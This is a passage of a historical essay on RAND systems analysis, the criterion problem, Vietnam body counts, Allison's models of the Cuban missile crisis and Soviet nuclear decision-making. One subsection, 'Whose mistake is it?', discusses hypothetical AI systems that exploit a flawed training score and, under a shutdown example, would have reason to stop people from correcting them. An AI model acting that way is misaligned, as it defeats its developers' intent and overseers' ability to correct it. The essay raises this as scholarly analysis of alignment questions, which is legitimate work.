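Paxson ranked the bombers by the damage they would do for a fixed cost, per pound of aircraft lost, and per crew lost. A turboprop (a propeller plane driven by a turbine) weighing about 107,000 pounds did best on the first two measures, and one weighing about 170,000 pounds did best on the third. But the Air Force had already ordered 87 jet bombers in 1948 and chosen an all-jet design for its next long-range bomber, the B-52.

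Paxson's most serious omission was everything after the first strike. General George Kenney, who headed the Air University, had his staff write a critique. They pointed out that returning bombers still had value because they could fly again, and that jets would probably do better over several strikes. Paxson had also left out other ways of using the force, such as a limited attack to stop a Soviet advance in Europe, or an attack on Soviet nuclear forces instead of industry.

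Other faults were bad forecasts, which a better objective would not have prevented. Paxson assumed that defense budgets would stay small, and President Truman's proposed budget for fiscal 1950 held defense to $14.3 billion. Then the Korean War began, and the Defense Department got more than $47 billion for fiscal 1951. Paxson's team also assumed that the United States would have no hydrogen bombs by 1960, but the country tested its first hydrogen device in 1952.

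Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, calls Paxson's study a debacle. He also criticizes the single strike and says the study totally ignored how little fissile material the country had. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the study's summary, quoted by Watts, which begins from "a fixed amount of fissile material". Paxson may have assumed an unrealistic amount, but he did treat the supply as limited.

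The Air Force's rejection doesn't clearly show that the objective was wrong. Its officers were mostly pilots, and according to Hounshell they wanted a bomber that far outperformed existing aircraft. They got a recommendation for many cheap, conventional ones instead. Watts thinks the B-52's long service vindicates the officers, but it doesn't show whether turboprops would have done worse in the war Paxson was studying. The Air Force took up systems analysis anyway, partly because it was useful in budget fights with the Navy.

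### The criterion problem

In January 1951, the RAND economist Charles Hitch and five colleagues wrote that picking the best weapon would require a "Social Utility function" that nobody had or knew how to derive. Analysts had to use a measurable substitute, which is how the criterion problem arises.

A ratio can be a poor substitute objective because it doesn't measure the total damage a force can do. Roland McKean, another RAND economist, compared a bombing system that destroys 10 targets for $1 billion with one that destroys 200 for $50 billion. The first destroys more targets per dollar, but it might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively". Watts presents this as a criticism of Paxson's ratios. It applies well to damage per pound or per crew lost, where the size of the force can vary, but not to damage for a fixed cost, because with a fixed budget, the force with the best ratio also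 does the most damage.

Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts usually took the first plausible measure that came to mind. If several came to mind, they tried them all and compromised among the answers. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (Hitch, 1956), he said that in his experience results were far more sensitive to the choice of measure than to the mathematical model, which got most of the attention. He suspected that analysts avoided the subject because it involved value judgments and so didn't seem scientific.

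One of Hitch's examples was protecting ships from submarines. The purpose of escorts was to get ships across the Atlantic. If an analyst instead aims to stop submarines from getting through the screen of escorts around a convoy, the best solution is probably to keep every ship in harbor. If the analyst forbids this, the next solution is to pack the escorts densely around a few convoys, which may leave too little cargo crossing the ocean. The analyst could add another rule, but Hitch advised distrusting any criterion that needs repeated constraints to keep it from giving absurd results.

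Hitch didn't think analysts could avoid narrow problems. Any large organization divides up its decisions, and suboptimization means choosing the best option at one of the lower levels. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, warned that a department can become more efficient by its own measure while making the whole firm less profitable. The remedy was to choose lower-level criteria that fit the aims of the level above.

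An example with made-up numbers shows how this can go wrong. The same budget buys either 500 bombers at bases near the Soviet Union or 300 at bases in the United States, where each bomber costs more because it has to fly farther. Each bomber that takes off destroys 0.4 targets on average. A surprise attack would destroy 85% of the bombers based near the Soviet Union, or 20% of those based in the United States.

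| | Bombers bought | Targets destroyed if the US strikes first | Bombers left after a surprise attack | Targets destroyed in retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward bases | 500 | 200 | 75 | 30 |
| Home bases | 300 | 120 | 240 | 96 |

An analyst who measures success by the number of targets destroyed in an American first strike will choose the forward bases. But if the aim is to deter a Soviet attack, the analyst should measure the force's ability to retaliate, and by that measure the forward force does less than a third as well as the alternative. Better data on bombing accuracy would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong force.

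### How the basing study differed

RAND had been working on a real version of this choice since 1951. After Paxson's study and an equally ambitious one on air defense, RAND gave up on a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower problems. Congress had authorized $1.5 billion for overseas bomber bases, and the Air Force wanted advice on where to put them. Albert Wohlstetter, then a consultant to RAND, nearly turned the job down because it looked tedious.

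Wohlstetter came to think that the important question was how to base and operate American bombers, given that the Soviet Union would soon be able to attack them on the ground. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) started from an existing plan for 1956, which kept most bombers at 30 bases in the United States in peacetime and sent nearly all the combat-ready medium bombers overseas once war began. Wohlstetter and his colleagues expected that, under this plan, enemy attacks would seriously damage most of the force on the ground.

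Flying from the United States and refueling in the air would have been safer but very expensive. A B-47, the main medium bomber, could fly out about 1,750 nautical miles and return without refueling. Extending that to 5,200 miles by air refueling would have multiplied the system's cost by ten. The analysts preferred to keep the bombers at bases in the United States and have them land overseas only long enough to refuel. Ships could then carry the fuel overseas cheaply in peacetime, and few bombers would be on exposed bases at any moment.

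Both teams changed their question as they worked. Paxson narrowed his to make it computable, while Wohlstetter widened his because the original left out the enemy's attack. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, Hitch (1960) later gave a general reason for widening the question. He argued that means at one level are ends at another, so an analyst may be unable to help with a small decision without also examining the larger aim.

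In other ways Wohlstetter was less ambitious. He took as given the bombers the Air Force already planned to buy and did not try to design an ideal force. His team did not run any very large computations, and they looked for a system that would do reasonably well in many situations. They gave the Air Force about 92 briefings as the work went on.

Watts, relying mainly on Andrew Marshall, a RAND colleague, reports that the main test became whether enough bombers would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. The Air Force accepted the main recommendation, and Quade, who had been Paxson's assistant, credited the study with saving a billion dollars in construction.

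That is a good record, but much of the praise comes from people who worked at RAND, and no war ever tested the recommendation. Wohlstetter and his colleagues said the Air Force's plans were already moving toward the system they preferred, so the study may have changed less than its reputation suggests. Hounshell thinks the attention the study gets has distorted the history of RAND.

### What Wohlstetter thought calculation could not settle

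Wohlstetter didn't think he had found a formula for choosing objectives. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (Wohlstetter, 1958), a lecture for an Air Force audience, he said that no rules could guarantee a good study. He said that asking useful questions, inventing alternatives and interpreting results mattered more than manipulating the model, although analysts spent most of their time on it.

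Even survival was an incomplete measure. An air force could protect its bombers by taking them apart and burying them under concrete in the Antarctic, but then they would pose no threat to the enemy. Wohlstetter preferred to count how many enemy targets a force with a given budget could destroy after being attacked, though he thought this criterion also needed widening.

Deterrence was especially hard to measure. Analysts mentioned it in their prefaces and then modeled only what would happen once a war had begun. Wohlstetter compared the problem to policing traffic. Hidden officers will probably catch more speeders, but visible ones may prevent more speeding, so a police force that maximizes arrests might choose the wrong tactic. Similarly, a bomber force that does well only if it strikes first may win a simulated war and still tempt the enemy to attack. Wohlstetter called such a force a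 provocation, with no value as a deterrent.

He was also skeptical of expected-value calculations that needed probabilities nobody knew. Hitch had compared two hypothetical forces. One relies on overseas bases and destroys 100 targets if the bases are available and 20 if they are not. The other flies from the United States and destroys 50 either way. If the bases have a 90% chance of being available, the first force has an expected result of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, far better than 50. But its worst case is 20, so a planner who cares most about the worst case would choose the second.

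Sometimes a rough judgment is enough. If p is the probability that the bases are available, the two forces are equally good on average when 100p + 20(1 − p) = 50, which gives p = 0.375. A planner who maximizes the expected number of targets doesn't have to decide whether p is 80% or 90%, since the first force is better whenever p is above 37.5%. Wohlstetter thought that judgments this rough were often possible, but he disliked both forces. He wanted analysts to invent a third that would do well with the bases and tolerably without them.

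He also distinguished bad luck from enemy action. An enemy may attack bases because a country depends on them, whereas depending on good weather doesn't make bad weather more likely.

### Vietnam

By the early 1960s Hitch was at the Pentagon, and military critics were using his kind of argument against Robert McNamara's analysts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* (1963) claimed that larger convoys in the Second World War lost a smaller share of their ships but delivered less cargo, because ships had to wait for one another and then for room to unload. The logic is sound, but the history is doubtful, since the magazine gave no source and Watts suggests that experience at sea supported the larger convoys.

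Critics often blame systems analysis for the Vietnam War as well, usually with the body count in mind. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, so counting the dead seemed a natural way to track progress. It also became a way to judge officers. Many units inflated their counts, and some included civilians. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed generals who had served in Vietnam, and most who answered said the counts were often inflated. Even accurate counts would have been a poor guide to whether South Vietnam's government could survive.

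From 1965 to 1968, American leaders bombed North Vietnam in increasing steps, with pauses, expecting the government in Hanoi to give in once the harm from continuing the war outweighed what it hoped to gain. It didn't give in. This was mainly a mistake about how another government would respond, which is a problem for the rational-actor model, and a planner with a good objective could have made it too.

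Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's systems analysis office, and his former assistant K. Wayne Smith argued in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* that the office had little part in running the Vietnam War and that Washington had analyzed its strategy too little. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports them. In 1967 Enthoven told McNamara that the enemy largely controlled its own losses by choosing when to fight, so sending more troops would not win a war of attrition.

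This doesn't excuse McNamara, whose enthusiasm for numbers extended well beyond the work of one office. But it makes Vietnam better evidence against bad measures of progress than against systems analysis as a method.

### Whose mistake is it?

Alignment theorists themselves warn about pursuing a bad objective very effectively, as Omohundro did with his example of the chess robot and its win counter. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early version of this warning in 1960, when he wrote that people who give a purpose to a machine they can't easily interfere with had better be sure it is the purpose they really want.

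The criticism about choosing the wrong objective may apply more to AI developers than to expected-utility theorists. A theorist who worries about a powerful AI with a flawed objective is making Hitch's criticism of careless analysts, while a developer who trains an AI on a convenient score is in a position more like Paxson's. Hitch's advice about constraints also seems relevant. If a developer keeps adding rules to stop an AI from getting a high score in absurd ways, the score is probably a bad criterion.

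The consequences could be worse with an AI that acts on its own. Paxson's study was advice that the Air Force was free to ignore. An AI with the wrong objective might pursue it directly and, under the assumptions of the shutdown example, would have a reason to stop people from correcting it.

This reply defends what alignment theorists say about objectives, but not their model of the agent. The warning is most worrying if a capable AI will pursue some objective consistently, across many situations, and well enough to exploit any gap between the measure and the real aim. A theorist could be right about the criterion problem but wrong that AI will behave this way. Hitch's complaint about casual choices also applies to the expected-utility maximizer, because its convenient mathematics is a poor reason to believe that future systems will resemble it.

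Paxson's study also contained an error of this kind. He and Quade used game theory to model duels between American bombers and Soviet fighters. Their model gave a fighter in one firing position a 60% chance of shooting down the bomber, but in the Second World War the figure had been 2%. A better objective would not have corrected this error, and it took combat records to reveal it.

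## What did the Cuban missile crisis show about treating a government as one rational actor?

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. President Kennedy learned of them two days later. He spent most of a week deliberating with a group of advisers called the ExCom, then announced a naval blockade on October 22. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

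The Cuban missile crisis ought to be an easy case for the rational-actor model. A small group at the top of a government, facing a threat of nuclear war, compared the options and picked one. Allison thought that made it a revealing test, because if routines and internal politics shaped even this decision, they probably shape more ordinary ones too.

### Allison's three models

Allison's three models lead people to look for different things when they explain a government's behavior.

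| Model | What needs explaining | What counts as an explanation | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | A choice made by the nation | A goal that makes the act a reasonable choice | The nation is less likely to do something if it becomes more costly or less likely to work |
| Organizational process | What particular organizations did | The routines that produced this behavior | Organizations will do tomorrow roughly what they are doing today |
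| Governmental politics | The result of bargaining among officials | Who took part, what they wanted and how much power they had | The result will change if different people take part or gain power |

Allison compared the models to three ways of understanding a game of chess. Someone who sees only the moves will assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, though, a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, might explain the moves better. Or several players might be bargaining over each move, so that one of them sacrifices the team's knight to make a rook more important.

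The organizational-process model starts from the fact that large groups need routines. Football players can't each do what they think best once a play begins, so the team practices plays in advance, and the quarterback only chooses which one to run. Similarly, a president can choose among things organizations already know how to do, but can't easily get them to do something new at short notice.

Allison's clearest illustration is Pearl Harbor. By December 7, 1941, the admiral commanding the US Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and reports that Japanese officials were burning their papers. Anyone who assumed a competent, unified actor would have expected the fleet to be at sea and planes to be patrolling Oahu. Instead, the Navy did the same things it had done on December 6, so looking at its routine would have given a better prediction.

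The governmental-politics model, which Allison called "bureaucratic politics" in 1968, drops the assumption that the leaders agree. Officials have different responsibilities and see different parts of the problem. They bargain, and the government may end up doing something none of them would have chosen.

### Why didn't the Soviet Union hide the missile sites?

The Soviet Union worked hard to keep its shipments secret. According to agents' reports, workers lowered trucks into the ships' holds, loaded them there and lifted them out under tarpaulins. Yet the crews who built the missile sites didn't camouflage them, and nearby defenses helped give them away. A CIA analyst noticed that some antiaircraft missile sites in western Cuba formed a trapezoid, a pattern used in the Soviet Union to protect strategic missiles. This was one of the clues that led to the U-2 flight of October 14.

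No single goal easily explains why the Soviets hid the missile shipments under tarpaulins but left the missile sites exposed. If Khrushchev wanted the Americans to find the missiles, he had little reason to hide the shipments. Soviet planners may have thought that camouflage wouldn't fool a U-2, but that explanation needs evidence that someone actually made this judgment.

Allison gave an organizational explanation in his 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*. The units that transported the missiles were used to secrecy, while the units that built the sites worked as they did at home, where they had no routine for camouflage. Bendor and Hammond (1992) note in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that the Soviets may also have had good engineering reasons for the standard site layout.

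Yesin, who served in the Soviet operation and later became chief of staff of the Strategic Missile Forces, gives a different account in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He says that standard concealment procedures did exist, but nobody adapted them to the Cuban landscape because only a very small circle of General Staff officers planned the operation, and none of them were missile specialists. Yesin was in a good position to know, though he may have been sympathetic to the missile troops.

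Yesin's account is still organizational, but it changes the explanation substantially. If he is right, the crews had a routine, but the planning was so secret that it excluded the people who knew how to use that routine. Soviet leaders presumably chose this secrecy deliberately, and they may have accepted a risk of mistakes to prevent leaks. A defender of the rational-actor model could therefore explain part of the failure, although the leaders probably did not foresee this particular mistake.

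The governmental-politics model adds little here. To use it, one would need to know whether anyone in Moscow had argued for better concealment and lost.

### Why did the United States choose a blockade?

The blockade is easy to explain as the choice of a rational actor. The ExCom considered six kinds of response: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missiles, and a blockade. Doing nothing would leave the missiles in place. Diplomacy might drag on until they were ready to fire. Castro didn't control the missiles, and an invasion would mean fighting Soviet troops. An air strike would kill Russians and might miss some of the missiles. A blockade would show resolve and give Khrushchev time to back down, and any fighting it led to would be in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was strongest.

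Allison accepted this account's claim that the missiles made a strong American reaction likely, given what the United States valued and the forces it had. But he thought the account left out why the government discovered the missiles when it did, why an air strike looked so unattractive, and how the Navy carried out the blockade.

The timing depended on how intelligence reached Washington. On September 12 an agent in Cuba saw the back of a missile on a highway, but his report took nine days to reach CIA headquarters. On September 19, before it arrived, the government's senior intelligence board concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Refugees had also reported missiles, but such reports were notoriously unreliable. The CIA already had a file of them five inches thick for 1959, when the Soviet Union had not yet sent Cuba any arms.

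Officials decided on October 4 to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the successful flight came ten days later, partly because the Air Force and the CIA disputed whose pilots should fly. Air Force pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's planes. The dispute makes sense if each organization was protecting its control over spy flights, but no sensible national goal explains why they would argue about this during an urgent search.

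The proposed air strike shows how an organization can shape a choice before a leader makes it. Kennedy and most of the ExCom at first liked the idea of a "surgical" strike that would destroy only the missiles. The Air Force instead planned as many as 500 sorties against airfields, storage depots and artillery as well as the missile sites. It classed the missiles as mobile, which seemed to rule out a small attack. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving a missile and setting it up again took six days. The surgical strike then became an option again, but Kennedy had already announced the blockade.

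A rational-actor theorist can correctly reply that Kennedy chose sensibly using the information he had. The organizational explanation accounts for that information, but Kennedy might have rejected the strike even if he had been better informed. The general in charge of tactical air forces told him that a surgical strike would be at most 90% effective. Allison says this was false, but even a somewhat better figure might not have reassured a president who knew that one surviving missile could destroy a city.

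The governmental-politics explanation begins before the United States discovered the missiles. Republicans were attacking Kennedy over Cuba ahead of the congressional elections. In September he responded by distinguishing defensive weapons from offensive ones, denied that there were any offensive ones in Cuba, and promised to act if they appeared. After that he could hardly ignore the missiles, even if they made little military difference. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told the ExCom at first that "a missile is a missile" wherever the Soviets launched it from. Allison thought this argument overlooked the political part of Kennedy's problem.

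McNamara then took up the blockade as the mildest response that still looked strong. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and Attorney General, opposed a surprise attack because it would resemble Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter and adviser, joined them. By Wednesday evening the people the president trusted most favored the blockade, while the air strike's supporters were mostly people he trusted less. Allison argued that if the missiles had been discovered in April 1961, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen would not have taken part in the discussions and the United States would probably have bombed Cuba. The claim is plausible but nobody can test it, and much else was different in 1961.

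The two rival models explain the date of the missiles' discovery, the form in which the air strike option reached the president, and the way support for the blockade grew, all of which the rational-actor model leaves out. But strategic reasoning is still needed to explain the crisis, because McNamara and Robert Kennedy both gave reasons for their views, and those reasons seem to have mattered.

### Did Allison make the rational actor too simple?

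Bendor and Hammond think Allison built a weak version of the rational-actor model and then judged it inadequate. His rational actor often seems to pursue a single goal, choose at a single moment, and know what each action will lead to. None of this follows from rationality. A utility function can combine many goals, and expected-utility calculations are designed to handle uncertainty.

To explain why the Soviets put missiles in Cuba, Allison followed analysts who tested possible goals one at a time and chose the one that best fit the details, which was to improve the nuclear balance. They ruled out defending Cuba because a smaller number of shorter-range missiles would have been enough. But Khrushchev could have wanted both, and an action can be the best overall choice without being the best way to achieve any one of its purposes.

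A rational actor may also care about the distant future. Kennedy worried about America's reputation for firmness, which could matter for years. Two governments with the same goals might therefore choose differently if one was more patient or more willing to take risks.

Bendor and Hammond's most serious complaint is that Allison's formal model leaves out the other side. Kennedy's best choice depended on what Khrushchev would do, and Khrushchev's depended on Kennedy. Allison discussed this when he described the blockade, but in his model a single actor picks the best option from a list. In game theory, analysts model the interaction directly and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

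A simple game illustrates the difference. The United States can inspect Cuba intensively or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles or not. The Soviets want to install missiles only if the inspection is casual, and the Americans want to inspect intensively only if there are missiles to find. For every pair of choices, one side would rather have chosen differently, so the only equilibrium is for both to be unpredictable.

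In their example, the American payoffs are 1 for an intensive inspection when there are missiles, −1 for an intensive inspection when there are none, −1 for a casual inspection when there are missiles, and 2 for a casual inspection when there are none. If the Soviets install missiles with probability q, the Americans do equally well either way when

q − (1 − q) = −q + 2(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.6. In equilibrium, then, the Soviets install missiles 60% of the time and hold back 40% of the time, with exactly the same goals in both cases. An observer who saw them hold back one year and install missiles the next might conclude that Soviet aims had changed, and would be wrong. (If one side moved first and the other could see what it had done, there would be no need to randomize.)

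This is a good reason not to treat Allison's study as a refutation of rational-choice explanations in general. But a richer model is also easier to fit to the facts afterward. Inventive observers can already find a goal to explain almost any act, and each added feature, such as patience, attitude to risk or beliefs about the opponent, gives them another way to do it. Bendor and Hammond show that a unified Soviet Union or United States could have behaved in more complicated ways than Allison allowed, but they do not show that either government was unified.

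### Do routines make organizations rigid?

Allison expected organizations to change slowly and in small steps. Bendor and Hammond object that simple rules can produce very complicated behavior. They illustrate this with Allison's own chess comparison. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with a few permitted moves, yet nobody can exhaust the possible games.

They also give a mathematical example. Suppose that an agency bases each decision on the previous one, using the rule

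x(t + 1) = 3.7 × x(t) × (1 − x(t)).

Starting from 0.4, the next values are about 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and the sequence never settles down. An observer might think it was random, although the rule is fixed and uses only the last decision. Bendor and Hammond argue that knowing that organizations follow routines isn't enough to predict what they will do, because one must also know which routines they follow and what triggers them. They don't claim that any real agency works like this example.

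Organizations can also do better than the people in them. They can divide a large problem among many specialists who work on it at the same time. They can also guard against individual failure by having several teams work separately on the same task, as the US Navy did for a key component of the Polaris missile. If each of n teams independently has a probability p of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For four teams that each have an even chance, this is 94%.

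Allison took much of his organizational-process model from Herbert Simon, yet the two men judged routines differently. Simon thought organizations helped people with limited minds act more rationally than they could alone. Bendor and Hammond argue that the difference arose because Simon compared an organization with a real person, whereas Allison had begun his book with a perfectly rational one. Without routines, the United States could not have photographed Cuba, interpreted the pictures or stopped a ship.

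Still, the Polaris calculation depends on independence, which the ExCom lacked when it considered the surgical air strike. It had many intelligent members, but they all relied on one Air Force estimate. More advisers don't help much if they all start from the same mistake. A separate group of experts found the error in the estimate when they looked at the missiles again.

### Was Kennedy really bargaining?

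The governmental-politics model has drawn the most criticism. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argued that it understates the president's power. A president appoints the heads of the departments, chooses whom to listen to and can dismiss people who won't cooperate. Krasner also worried about responsibility, because if policy emerges from a struggle among officials, voters can't fairly blame the president for it, and presidents have a ready excuse when things go wrong.

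Bendor and Hammond find little bargaining in Allison's own evidence. Nobody on the ExCom traded a vote on Cuba for a favor elsewhere, and the members didn't compromise between an air strike and doing nothing. Kennedy had at first wanted the air strike, but strong arguments against it, including his brother's, changed his mind without his having to make a deal. By the end, he and his closest advisers favored the blockade.

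They also point out that people who share a goal can disagree fiercely about how to achieve it. Everyone on the ExCom presumably wanted the missiles gone without a nuclear war, but they disagreed about what Khrushchev would do if American planes bombed his troops. Better evidence could settle such an argument, though it may look like politics from outside, but evidence alone can't settle a conflict between people who want different things.

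Allison's best-known prediction, that where officials stand depends on where they sit, did poorly too. McNamara ran the Defense Department and opposed the attack that his generals wanted. Sorensen had no department to defend. Allison allowed for personality, friendships and past commitments as well as position, but this makes the model harder to test, because personality can explain any official who disagrees with his department. David Welch, a political scientist, reviewed both of Allison's alternative models in 1992 and likewise found that officials' positions were a poor guide to their preferences and that routines constrained leaders less than Allison had supposed.

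### What later records changed

Allison wrote only a few years after the crisis and relied heavily on books by people close to Kennedy. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes these early writings as portraits of a heroic president and his brother who made the Soviets back down. Allison was more skeptical of these books than most readers were, but he could only reinterpret the facts they gave him. Evidence from the Soviet side was especially scarce. Garthoff, who had worked on the crisis at the State Department, reported in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that new Soviet information significantly changed Americans' understanding of Moscow's decisions.

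Later research has cast doubt on some of Allison's best stories. He claimed that Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time, and that the Navy quietly left it where it was. He inferred this partly from where a destroyer's crew boarded the freighter *Marcula*. That was weak evidence of the blockade's position, since the Navy had been trailing the freighter all night. In 1978 the political scientist Dan Caldwell disputed the claim, using Navy records declassified after Allison wrote.

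Another example concerned the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Allison wrote that Kennedy had ordered their removal before the crisis, and treated their continued presence as a case of officials failing to carry out an order. The historian Barton Bernstein argued that Kennedy had only asked what could be done to get the missiles out, in which case no organization disobeyed him.

The Jupiters also turned out to be part of the settlement. On October 27 Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would be removed, and the president kept this from most of the ExCom. In Allison's account, Kennedy had refused to trade them because a concession in the middle of a crisis would damage the alliance. The secret assurance fits Krasner's picture of a powerful president better than Allison's picture of a player who must bargain with the others. It also shows the danger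 of inferring a government's reasoning from its public acts, because the public record left out this concession for years.

Even the end of the crisis left more unsettled than it seemed to. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* notes that the two governments kept arguing for weeks about Soviet bombers in Cuba and about inspections.

Although some corrections to Allison's account weaken the organizational-process model, at least one supports it. Allison described how, on October 24, Kennedy learned that Soviet ships had stopped short of the blockade. The journalist Michael Dobbs later showed that the ships carrying weapons had mostly turned back the day before. Kennedy was therefore making decisions about a confrontation at sea using information that was about a day old. Allison missed this, but it is the kind of delay that analysts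 using his model would look for.

### Testing the models against evidence

The crisis showed that the claim that a government acted as a single actor needs its own evidence. One way to check the claim is to see whether the details of what the government did fit together. The Soviets hid the missile shipments but left the missile sites exposed, a sign that different people had handled the two without a shared plan. The crisis doesn't show that governments are irrational, or that nobody should ever describe one as a single actor.

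Organizational explanations also need checking, because it is too easy to blame a routine for anything that looks foolish. Anyone who offers one should identify the routine and show that the organization was already following it. Allison could do this for the slow passage of agents' reports to Washington. His case was weaker for the camouflage, because the routine he thought was missing may have existed. Similarly, anyone who explains a decision by bargaining should show that the most powerful person involved had to accept something they didn't want. That evidence is mostly lacking for the blockade.

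In 1968 Allison used the models to predict when North Vietnam would surrender. A rational actor would quit once the costs of fighting outweighed the benefits, and the Americans bombing North Vietnam were counting on this. But in the five earlier wars Allison had examined, the losing side always held on past that point. A possible explanation, based on his organizational-process model, was that armies give their leaders distorted reports of how a war is going and nobody has a routine for surrendering. Using the governmental-politics model, he predicted that North Vietnam would give up when Hanoi had "a change of leaders", or at least a shift of power among them.

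Allison was right to doubt that bombing would work in the simple way the rational-actor model suggested. But he assumed that North Vietnam would eventually surrender, and all three predictions concerned when it would do so. North Vietnam never surrendered. The war continued after its leader, Ho Chi Minh, died in 1969, and American troops went home in 1973.

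## How well did rational-actor assumptions describe Soviet nuclear policy?

American officials had to judge whether the Soviet Union would ever start a nuclear war and what nuclear weapons it would build. Treating the Soviet government as one rational actor worked fairly well for the first question and badly for the second. Much of the evidence comes from interviews that former Soviet officials gave around the end of the Cold War, but a few analysts at RAND had seen the problem with this assumption nearly thirty years earlier.

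### Doubts inside RAND

RAND analysts often forecast Soviet forces by asking what a well-informed planner in Moscow would buy. Forecasts could be very wrong. Around 1960, Americans feared a "missile gap" when the Soviets had very few long-range missiles. In a 1963 memorandum, Joseph Loftus and Andrew Marshall argued that forecasters also had to allow for Soviet bureaucracy and budgets. Military services tend to ask for more of the bases, equipment and career officers they already have. The force a well-informed planner would choose may therefore be a poor guide to the one a country will have in ten years.

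Marshall spent much of the next decade on this idea. In 1966 he argued that analysts needed to study how Soviet organizations made decisions, and Allison drew on his work for the organizational-process model. By the early 1970s Marshall was also criticizing the common picture of the arms race, in which each side promptly responds to the other's moves, because organizations with their own habits and budgets might respond late or not at all.

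James Schlesinger, an economist who directed strategic studies at RAND in the late 1960s, shared this interest. In 1973 he became Secretary of Defense and brought Marshall to the Pentagon to run the Office of Net Assessment, which compared American and Soviet forces. The idea was useful there because, if Soviet organizations had predictable habits, the United States could choose weapons that would draw them into expensive responses. Marshall argued, for example, that American bombers were worth having partly because they kept the Soviets spending heavily on air defense.

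Schlesinger still thought that threats could influence Soviet leaders. As Secretary, he announced that the United States might answer a conventional invasion of Western Europe with a small number of nuclear strikes. Many people doubted that a nuclear war could stay small, and he suspected that the Soviets doubted it too. He thought the threat would work anyway, because if the Soviets expected any American strike to lead to an all-out war, they had even more reason not to invade. This is rational-actor reasoning, but it doesn't conflict with Marshall's work, because a government may buy weapons out of habit and still think carefully before starting a war.

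### What did former Soviet officials say?

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) compared American beliefs about Soviet nuclear policy with what people who had helped make that policy recalled in interviews. Marshall's office sponsored the study. Hines, a former army officer who had analyzed Soviet strategy in Washington during the 1980s, used the same interviews in a doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995).

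The published interviews cover 22 people from the Soviet side, including generals, military analysts, managers from the missile industry and staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The most informative was General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked for 26 years on the General Staff, the body that planned Soviet military operations. The interviews also cover seven Americans, including Schlesinger and Harold Brown, another former Secretary of Defense.

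For each topic, Hines set out what American experts and officials had believed, then what the Soviet interviewees said, and judged who had been closer. His American sources included the official intelligence estimates of 1976 and 1983 and a rival 1976 report by outside experts known as Team B. The director of American intelligence had picked Team B's members for their gloomy view of Soviet intentions. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war "could be fought and won".

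The interviews suggest that these leaders feared nuclear war. In 1972 the General Staff showed them the results of a hypothetical American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industry. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, then had to press a button to order a practice retaliation. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev turned pale, that his hand trembled, and that he repeatedly asked his defense minister, Andrei Grechko, whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leaders never took part in another nuclear exercise.

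In 1968 the head of the main Soviet missile research institute told defense officials that the country couldn't win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In the early 1970s, analysts modeled a war in Europe and found that using 2% of the available nuclear weapons would halt all operations for two days. The General Staff accepted the results, but the Central Committee rejected them and ordered new battlefield nuclear weapons.

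Most American officials had correctly believed that the Soviets wanted to avoid nuclear war but would fight if one came. Some had been too optimistic in thinking that Moscow accepted rough equality in nuclear weapons. The Soviet interviewees admitted to seeking superiority, because they didn't trust a balance that the next American invention might upset.

The testimony on preemption, meaning a strike against an enemy who seems about to attack, is more complicated. In the 1960s Soviet missiles took five or six hours to fuel and another two or three to fit with warheads. An American attack would probably have destroyed them before they could be launched, so the military planned to strike first if one looked imminent. Grechko said he would not repeat the mistakes of 1941, when Germany caught the Soviet Union by surprise.

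At a meeting near Yalta in July 1969, the Soviet leadership decided that its forces should be able to respond after an American launch. By the mid-1970s some missiles could leave their silos about a minute after an order, and the Soviets could hope to fire before incoming warheads landed. Danilevich said the country had renounced preemption by 1980, but Hines concluded that the military never entirely gave it up.

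American officials had asked the Soviets to believe that a nuclear war could stay limited. The Soviets publicly refused and threatened to answer even one nuclear weapon with a massive attack. But from the late 1970s, the General Staff privately studied smaller responses. If the Americans launched 20 strikes, the Soviets might reply with 15 or 30, though the planners thought an equal number against similar targets would be best. Danilevich described one package of six missiles for Europe and two for the United States, and admitted that the planners didn't know how it would turn out.

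Hines pressed Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee official who had worked closely with the top decision-makers, to say what they would really have done after three American strikes on remote military sites. Kataev answered "I just don't know" after a long and apparently painful pause.

### Who decided how many missiles to build?

By most of the interviewees' accounts, industrial ministries and the officials who oversaw them largely decided which weapons the Soviet armed forces would get, and they cared most about keeping production lines running. This was the biggest surprise, because American analysts had assumed that Soviet generals decided what they needed and that factories supplied it.

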